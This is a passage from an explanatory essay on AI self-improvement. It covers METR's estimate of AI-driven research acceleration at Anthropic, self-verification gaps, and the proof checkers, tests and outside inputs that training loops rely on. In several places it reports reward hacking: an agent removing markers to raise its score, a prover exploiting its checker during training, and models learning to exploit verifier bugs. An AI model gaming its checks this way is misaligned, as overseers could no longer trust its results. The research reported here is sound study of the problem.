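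Those moments favour the models because the researchers had chosen badly in all of them. At 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 42 per cent of the time, so the model would sometimes be a useful adviser but a poor replacement for the researcher.

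### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can use AI for most of its research tasks without developing better models any faster, for instance if the remaining tasks take up most of the time. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

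METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

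METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free access to the company's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If the rate went from 10 points a year to 19, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9-fold.

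| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

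The 1.4 figure has more than one possible explanation. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added Anthropic's latest internal models.

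Benchmarks are another source of uncertainty. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that software or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much. Many of the benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, so further progress is harder to measure.

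METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

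METR disclosed some of its disagreements with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's leading indicators.

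The factor of two is part of a safety threshold that Anthropic set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

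Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it did double Anthropic's rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the developer's methods use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Suppose more compute and better methods each contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units would require three units from better methods, three times the previous amount.

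Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experimental compute equal importance, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so tripling progress would take nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much, or about ten times after allowing for the easiest discoveries having already been made. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models, which is roughly consistent with these estimates. However, self-reports are unreliable, and the calculation assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

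Tadepalli (2026) questions that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once we count this extra compute separately. METR's finding doesn't settle the question, because it concerns compute for training, not for experiments.

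Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, making progress in methods 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour if experimental compute stayed the same, or 2.5 times as much of both. Increasing labour alone by 2.5 times would make progress 1.66 times as fast, which is 44 per cent of the total increase.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made compute more useful, then AI was indirectly responsible for the whole increase, even though the models did not make the chips. In autocatalytic terms, a better catalyst led the company to use more compute, which is part of the food set.

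Another objection is that AI assistance may not be the main cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were still too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

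This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers and METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI since then, and METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist hadn't seen. If progress at both companies accelerated again without a matching rise in compute, the late arrival of reasoning training would be a much weaker explanation. For now, the evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the speedup.

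### The work people still do

People still choose the problems. Anthropic says its researchers' main advantage is judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. Claude has increased the need for that judgement, because staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

People also decide what counts as success. They wrote the evaluators for AlphaEvolve and the scoring rules for the safety experiment. This work matters because a model can raise its score without doing what the researchers wanted, as the agent that removed the markers shows.

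Checking the results is becoming a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that human reviewers have struggled to keep up with the amount of code Claude writes, and the company now uses Claude as a reviewer too. People also have to correct Claude or take over when it goes wrong. In May 2026, about a quarter of Claude's sessions on the most open-ended tasks still did not clearly succeed.

METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this might soon change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

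Even a small human role can limit how fast a project goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend five of them choosing directions and judging results. If AI did the rest ten times as fast, the project would take 14.5 days, and the human share of the time would rise from a twentieth to about a third. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take five days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program can run when they speed up only part of it.

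## How the outputs are checked

People can hand more of the checking over to AI if a model is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. Such a model can rate its own answers, and a developer can then train it on the ones it rates highest.

Training a model on its own output without selection gives it nothing new to learn, since a perfect imitation would be the same model. If the outputs are filtered first, the successor learns to imitate only those that pass.

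### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a filter helps. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the outputs of a model *f*, and *J*(*f*, *g*) their average quality after a model *g* has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*, *g*) − *J*(*f*).

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and, as a checker, approves 80 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 right ones and 12 wrong ones. The share of right answers is 73 per cent among those approved and 40 per cent overall, so the gap is 33 points. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many it rejected.

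A model that is already right 99 per cent of the time can't have a gap of more than one point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 33/60, or 0.55.

A positive gap improves the model only if training on the filtered answers teaches it to match their quality. The model must also give varied answers, or the filter has nothing to choose between. The model doesn't need to know how to repair a bad answer, which helps because models often fail to correct their mistakes even when someone points them out, according to work cited in Zhang and colleagues' review of introspection.

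Song and colleagues had models from several families answer each question 128 times and score their own answers. They then measured the gap in accuracy between the answers a model scored highly and all of its answers. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap, although they solved some of the problems. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the compute used in pretraining. When one model checked another's answers, a larger checker widened the gap, and a larger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect.

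How much a model gains from checking its own answers also depends on the task. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, yet only the largest models benefited from checking their sudoku answers. For a Qwen2 model with 72 billion weights, filtering the answers this way raised accuracy from 9 to 26 per cent. On trivia questions the gain was below one percentage point for every model tested, presumably because checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it.

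In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. While still learning a fact, the models could recognise a true statement of it before they could produce the answer, and this gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers changed a fact, the models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model in this state would be a poor filter for outdated facts in its own training data.

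### Why the gap closes

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. That wouldn't happen if the checker's error rates stayed the same. In the example above, each round would then multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by four, raising accuracy from 40 per cent to 73, 91 and then 98.

Some mistakes, however, look right to the model every time. Suppose 40 per cent of its answers are right and 20 per cent make the same convincing mistake. The checker approves both groups and rejects everything else. After one round, 67 per cent of the model's answers are right and the rest make the convincing mistake. The checker approves all of them, so the gap is zero and the model stays at 67 per cent.

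Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with differential equations. *U*ₛ is the model's uncertainty when it answers directly, and *U*ᵥ its uncertainty in the answers it selects after checking several. Lower values are better. Writing *G* for the gap *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ, a slightly simplified version of their model is

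d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*kG* and d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*kG*.

If α is larger than β, answering improves faster than checking, and the gap between them shrinks exponentially. The total improvement in answering is α/(α − β) times the initial gap. This equals the initial gap if checking never improves (β = 0), and ten times the initial gap if checking improves nine-tenths as fast as answering. A loop can therefore improve its answering much more if its checker also improves.

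The exponential curves fitted the experimental results well. But the experiments measured ability by the model's confidence in its answers, and a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Tests and proof checkers

The verifiers that developers use fall into four broad kinds:

| Verifier | Who made it | What it can judge | How it fails | Can the loop produce a better one? |
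|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution and unit tests | Programmers | Whether code gives the expected results in the cases tested | Misses faults that no test covers | Partly, since models can write more tests |
| Formal proof checker | Programmers and logicians | Whether a proof follows from the axioms | Software bugs, or a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one | Partly, since models can help find bugs |
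| Reward or judge model | Developers, often using human ratings | Almost any output | Blind spots that training can exploit | Yes, in several experiments |
| People | Nobody in the loop | Almost any output, and whether the goal is worthwhile | Slow, inconsistent, and may miss errors | No, but models can take over some checks |

A unit test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the SWE-bench benchmark, uses two sets of tests for each bug. One set checks that the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken other parts of the program.

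METR (2026) asked how often changes that pass these tests would be good enough for real use. Four active maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

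Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Valid changes rarely failed the tests. In a small sample of changes that had failed, maintainers found a valid one for only 1 of 27 bugs. Accepting bad work harms a self-training loop more than rejecting good work, because the model trains on whatever passes.

METR doesn't regard the result as a fixed limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. By mid-2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as human code at the company.

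Some mathematical answers can be checked exactly. Finding an integral can be hard, but differentiating the answer shows whether it is right. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses an exact check on integrals in a loop where one model sets problems for another. Without the check, a meaningless problem can pass for a hard one because the second model fails to solve it. The check also found invalid material in collections that models had labelled by consensus.

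Formal proof checkers extend this kind of certainty to much of mathematics. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, checks every step with a small core program called the kernel. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that the training reward is typically all or nothing, depending on whether the finished proof passes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the DeepSeek-Prover systems, which also train on their own proofs that pass the checker.

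Most known failures come from the software around the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a checker that originally tested a proof's syntax and whether the theorem's definition was unchanged. The model could still edit everything around the theorem, and it learned to exploit this during training. The developers wrote a stricter check and resumed training from an earlier point, which largely stopped the cheating. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a properly checked proof. The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

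The kernel can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one in July 2026 with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a specially written program make the kernel accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even when using the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

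Lean's developers fixed both kernel bugs. Neither bug is a reason to doubt ordinary proofs, because triggering it requires a program designed to exploit it. But reinforcement learning can reward a model for finding such an exploit. Hulin's discovery also shows that a model can help improve a checker that people built.

### Judge models and people

Developers use reward or judge models for questions that no test or proof checker can decide, such as whether an essay is persuasive. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge with the best benchmark scores may not be the best one to train with. One reward model scored 86 per cent on a standard benchmark for judges, the highest of the methods compared. Yet the model trained with it averaged 59.7 per cent across 12 other benchmarks, the lowest result in the comparison. The best was 69.3 per cent.

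A likely reason is that training changes the answers the judge has to score. A benchmark's answers are fixed, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, including bad answers that the judge overrates. Mistakes that the judge rarely makes on the benchmark can therefore become common during training.

People can judge the widest range of work, but they are slow and often disagree, as METR's maintainers did. They also miss errors. Anthropic tested an automated Claude reviewer on its past code and found that having it review every change would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

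This is good evidence that a model can find errors that experts have missed, though Claude would still have missed two-thirds of the bugs. The figure leaves out false alarms, which would take up engineers' time. Anthropic describes the code as the work of its engineers, so Claude was mostly looking for human mistakes. It may do worse on code written by Claude, because the reviewer could miss the same errors as the writer.

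### Does the signal have to be independent?

Zenil and colleagues argue that sustained self-improvement needs a signal of correctness from outside the model family being improved, since without one, scores could rise only because the models in the family agree more with each other.

A self-training loop can have its outputs checked from outside without relying on human data. A chess program can generate every game it trains on, but the rules of chess still determine who won. A theorem prover can write all its own conjectures and proofs, but it can't change what the proof checker accepts. Both systems can keep improving while the share of human-written material falls almost to zero. Self-play and proof search are therefore consistent with the argument.

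The argument risks becoming impossible to refute, because whenever a loop improves, someone can find an outside influence and call it the independent signal. A testable version is that a model's own judgements can't improve it at all. Song and colleagues' results count against it, since many models had a positive gap when they checked their own answers. But the gap closed after two or three rounds, which supports the weaker claim that a model's own judgements soon stop helping.

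Majority voting can help or fail, depending on how often a model's individual answers are right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures the gap between the accuracy of a model's most common answer and that of a single answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question three times. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time. This is why R-Zero's labels could get worse as its questions became harder.

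Zenil and colleagues think the hardest case is a system whose evaluator must also improve. The rules of chess never need to change, but a model learning to do original science would need increasingly good ways to judge its results.

### Models that become better judges

Several experiments have improved the judge inside the loop. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one to assess proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check directly. Mathematical experts scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge earned a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. But the judge could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that wasn't there. The researchers therefore had experts grade the judge's explanations too, and used those grades to train a second judge that checks whether the reported flaws are real.

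The two judges then labelled new proofs without experts. For each proof, the first judge wrote several independent reviews, and the second checked any flaws they reported. If the second judge confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no review found a genuine flaw, the proof received a score of 1. The software discarded unclear cases or sent them to people. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. With a lot of computation per problem, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed the results.

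Repeated checking works well for mistakes that the judge sometimes detects. If one review has a 30 per cent chance of catching a flaw, ten independent reviews have about a 3 per cent chance of all missing it. But if the judge never detects the flaw, more reviews won't help.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses no expert labels in its loop. Like R-Zero, it has a Challenger and a Solver, but a Judge scores the answers. To train the Judge, the software pairs answers and assumes one is better based on how the models produced them. It ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. It also ranks an answer built up from smaller subtasks above one written in a single attempt.

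Those assumptions were often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8, the outside evaluator, rated the answer built from subtasks higher in only 21 per cent of first-round comparisons. That share later rose to between 70 and 80 per cent. Claude's agreement with the other ranking fell from 88 to about 66 per cent as the tasks became harder.

J-Zero nevertheless improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with four billion weights:

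| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a fixed Judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, so training the Judge helped. But the Judge began as a reward model that other researchers had already trained. Without further training, that model was enough to produce 82 per cent of J-Zero's total gain on checkable tasks and 60 per cent on open-ended ones.

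Other projects also depended on outside help. In EvoLM, one model learns both to answer questions and to write the criteria for scoring the answers. A separate small judge that never changes applies the criteria, and the questions come from an existing collection. Training uses no human ratings and treats the model's newer answers as better than its older ones, which could reinforce a decline if training went wrong. *VeriFine* (2026) alternated between improving a judge and improving a model that reasons about physical actions. Over three rounds, the model's score rose from 60.6 to 71.6 according to a fixed evaluator that had reference answers. The final judge, which did not see those answers, was almost as accurate as the evaluator.

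These experiments show that a loop can improve on the judge it started with, which is the main point against a strict reading of Zenil and colleagues' argument. But none shows a loop creating its first reliable judge from nothing.

### Outside verifiers and the RAF test

Even if every loop needs an independent verifier, a loop can still contain a RAF set, because the food set can supply catalysts. In the seven-reaction pipeline, the execution checker is food and catalyses reaction 6, so the reaction passes the test even though no model built the checker. The *E. coli* network similarly relies on metals, which no cell can make.

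A judge model could replace the execution checker, but the label "judge" would then have to stand for a specified level of accuracy, just as "model" stands for specific abilities. If a judge can reach that level only by learning from expert scores, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, those scores become another reactant in reaction 5 and another item in the food set. Training doesn't use the scores up, so the same scores could train many judges, even after the experts had stopped adding new ones.

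## What the loop takes from outside

Expert scores are one of many things a self-training loop takes from outside. The food set of the seven-reaction pipeline has only five items, but some of them combine several inputs. "Compute", for example, includes chips, data centres, electricity and the money to pay for them.

| Input | What happens to it in use | AI's part in supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | They survive each run, but wear out or go out of date | Small improvements to chip designs and to the scheduling of work |
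| Electricity | Each run consumes it | Little, though more efficient software reduces the need |
| Human text | It remains available | None for old text, but newly collected text includes model output |
| Expert data and training environments | They remain available, but teach less once a model has mastered them | Models write many tasks and some of the scores |
| Conversations with users | They remain available | Models write half of every conversation |
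| Money | The developer spends it | Customers pay to use the models |
| People's labour and decisions | Their time is gone, but they can do the next job | Models take over many of the tasks |

### Chips, data centres and electricity

A training run needs chips and training software together, so they catalyze it jointly. Chips do resemble catalysts, since they carry out a step and are still there afterwards. But if chips alone counted as a catalyst, every step would have one in the food set, and a pipeline could pass the test even if its models catalyzed nothing. Listing compute as a reactant in every reaction has the same effect as making it part of a joint catalyst, because either way the step can't happen without it.

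The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together were probably using less than half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

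Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.286 billion, so compute and infrastructure cost about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Some of that spending presumably went to running Claude for customers rather than developing new models.

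Anthropic plans to spend much more on compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the two totals probably cover different things. Even $567 billion would last more than 30 years at the rate of the first half of 2026.

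Electricity and construction could slow this growth. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing and power grid expansion among the possible limits on AI progress, and Cunningham and colleagues add capital.

AI itself contributes a little to the supply of compute. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved job scheduling in Google's data centres and simplified a circuit in the design of an AI chip.

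### Experiments and final training runs

A final training run produces a model that the developer releases. In the pipeline this is reaction 7, and it accounts for surprisingly little of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public:

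| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies used the rest of the compute to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never released. Most research compute therefore goes toward finding out what to train and how.

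The percentages are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run, and MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent without its Hailuo video models. They also measure spending rather than calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably take a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

OpenAI's spending on research compute has grown since then, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute now runs the models that help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, but its current size is not public.

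### Human text

People predict that human text will run short because each generation of models trains on more text than the last, so developers will eventually have trained on everything available, even though training doesn't use the text up. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that this will happen in 2028 for public text.

The date of the shortage depends more on how fast training collections grow than on how much usable text exists. If the collections tripled in size every year, doubling the stock of usable text would postpone the shortage by only about eight months.

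After 2028, developers could still train every new model on the same human text. A shortage of new text would therefore limit how fast models improve, but human text would remain in the food set.

Economists disagree about how serious the limit would be. Cunningham and colleagues list several papers that treat data as a possible bottleneck and one, by Ho and colleagues, that argues the opposite. According to Ho and colleagues, most improvements in training methods have the same effect as adding data. If a new method lets a model learn as much from one page as the old method did from two, the developer has in effect doubled its data.

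Newly collected text is also a less purely human input than it was, because some of it is now the output of earlier models.

### Paid data and conversations

Developers also pay for data that nobody would otherwise have produced, such as a physicist's worked solutions or a lawyer's ratings of contracts. Companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI supply this data. Developers buy training environments too, which are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score, for example a software project with a hidden set of tests. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what AI developers spend on data, so this input is much harder to estimate than compute.

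Models already do some of this work, as Absolute Zero and DeepSeekMath-V2 show, but in both cases people had supplied the means of checking.

Conversations with users are partly a product of the loop, because the model writes the replies. A better model also attracts more users, who bring more questions and corrections. Rivals can also collect conversations with the model. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If so, Claude's replies were food for MiniMax's loop, meaning an input that the loop did not produce itself.

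### Money and people

Money can buy most of the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers have mostly financed their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, but that is changing at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the company has raised $141 billion in total, still has $131 billion, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Customers' payments therefore covered its costs for those six months, though they are far smaller than its future commitments.

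The models obtain chips indirectly. They do work for customers, who pay the developer, and the developer buys chips with the money. But the customers and the chip makers are both outside the loop, and either could stop trading.

The number of people involved is still rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. Models have since taken over much of the coding, but people still choose the goals and judge the results.

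Designers of self-copying machines expected the machines to take over their own control in stages. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe early factories whose operators send every command from outside, and later ones that gradually come to control themselves. AI development is somewhere in the middle of that sequence.

### Where to draw the boundary

Whether chips count as food depends on where we draw the boundary of the loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops, each of which would bring more of the work inside:

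| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | What moves out of the food set | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | The labour of AI researchers | About three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Many months to make enough of the new chips |
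| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running chip factories | The factories and the chips | Years to build a factory |

If the loop includes only software, every chip is food, meaning an input from outside. Adding chip technology brings the designs inside, but people still have to make the chips. If chip production is added too, the remaining food is mostly ore, sunlight and the text that people have already written.

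Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software work first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can record their own staff doing it. Chip technology is developed at other companies, where knowledge tends to pass from master to apprentice and experiments need physical equipment. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics had been progressing relatively slowly when they wrote.

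The choice of three loops has been called "somewhat arbitrary", since each could be divided further. For instance, a new chip design can go into production within weeks, whereas a better lithography machine (which prints the circuits) has to be built and installed first. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter requirement, that a fully self-sufficient factory must make all its own parts and every tool needed to make them. For chips, those tools include the lithography machines, the machines that make those, and so on.

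The boundary of the loop should depend on what AI systems produce, not on who owns it. Chips that Anthropic rents from another company are an outside input. If Anthropic moved the same work to chips in its own data centre, those chips would still be an outside input, because its models would have done no more to produce them.

A boundary can also be so narrow or so wide that the answer becomes trivial. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse, which almost any machine could do. Some self-training experiments come uncomfortably close to this example because they start with a finished base model and adjust it slightly.

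At the other extreme, we could draw the boundary around the whole economy. Freitas and Merkle point out that the factories of the United States can together make more factories. Critics objected that this economy contains people, without whom it would stop. Freitas and Merkle replied that a system that makes all its own structure is self-replicating, whether people or machines control it. That definition is reasonable for a factory. For an AI pipeline, however, people belong in the food set, because if we put them inside the boundary, the pipeline becomes self-sustaining in the same sense as the rest of human industry, and we learn nothing about what the AI contributes.

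### Making almost everything

NASA's report came from a summer 1980 study in which a team designed a 100-ton factory to land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. To be fully self-sufficient, the factory would have to obtain all its materials, generate all its energy and control all its work.

The team measured partial self-sufficiency with the Tukey ratio, the mass of supplies from outside divided by the total mass of inputs needed to make a copy. A factory that needs nothing from Earth has a ratio of zero. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had suggested that a lunar plant could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own needs. The engineers called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that an animal needs in small quantities but can't make.

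Vitamin parts are usually easier to import than to make. The team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements it was made of. In each of three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply over 90 per cent of the material. Supplying all of it would take 45 kilograms per kilogram of factory if the factory was simplified to use only 18 elements, and almost 3,000 if it used the full range of industrial materials.

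Microelectronics usually headed the list of vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's explanation that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment. Microchips, the hardest thing for a lunar factory to make, are also the main physical input to AI.

An invented example shows why a small gap matters. The study's appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the lunar factory would have about a million parts, with roughly 1,000 kinds and 1,000 copies of each. Suppose a factory can build one copy of itself every year and has all the materials it needs, but can't make some kinds of part. Earth sends 10,000 of the missing parts each year, and the factories store any they don't use immediately.

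| Kinds of part it can make | Imported parts per copy | Factories after ten years | If Earth sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 (99%) | 10,000 | 11 | 1 |
| 995 (99.5%) | 5,000 | 21 | 1 |
| 999 (99.9%) | 1,000 | 101 | 1 |
| 1,000 (100%) | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

A factory that makes 99 per cent of its parts depends on Earth just as completely as one that makes half of them, since neither can finish a copy without a delivery. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets the same deliveries complete ten times as many copies, but in the long run the number of factories still grows only as fast as the deliveries allow. That number can keep doubling only if the factories make all their own parts or the deliveries keep doubling too.

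AI development has so far been in the second position, because outside suppliers have kept increasing the number of chips. The example also suggests a reason for caution about figures such as the share of new code that Claude writes at Anthropic, since a percentage of the code, the parts or the cost doesn't show whether the work could continue without the rest.

The effect of missing items depends on which reactions need them. In the *E. coli* network, removing the single food item "Protein" eliminated most of the reactions. Removing another item might have eliminated only one reaction at the end of a chain.

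### Needing food is no objection

A self-training loop can be autocatalytic even though it takes these inputs from outside. In a 1955 remark quoted by NASA, the mathematician John Kemeny pointed out that if reproduction meant creating something out of nothing, human beings couldn't reproduce either. Freitas and Merkle add that people must eat vitamin C, while most other vertebrates make their own. The definition of a RAF set also allows food from outside, because a network couldn't build anything without it.

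The electricity AI companies buy and the human books they train on correspond to the simple molecules that Kauffman's autocatalytic set takes from its surroundings and turns into its own members. Using these inputs is therefore not a reason to reject the comparison.

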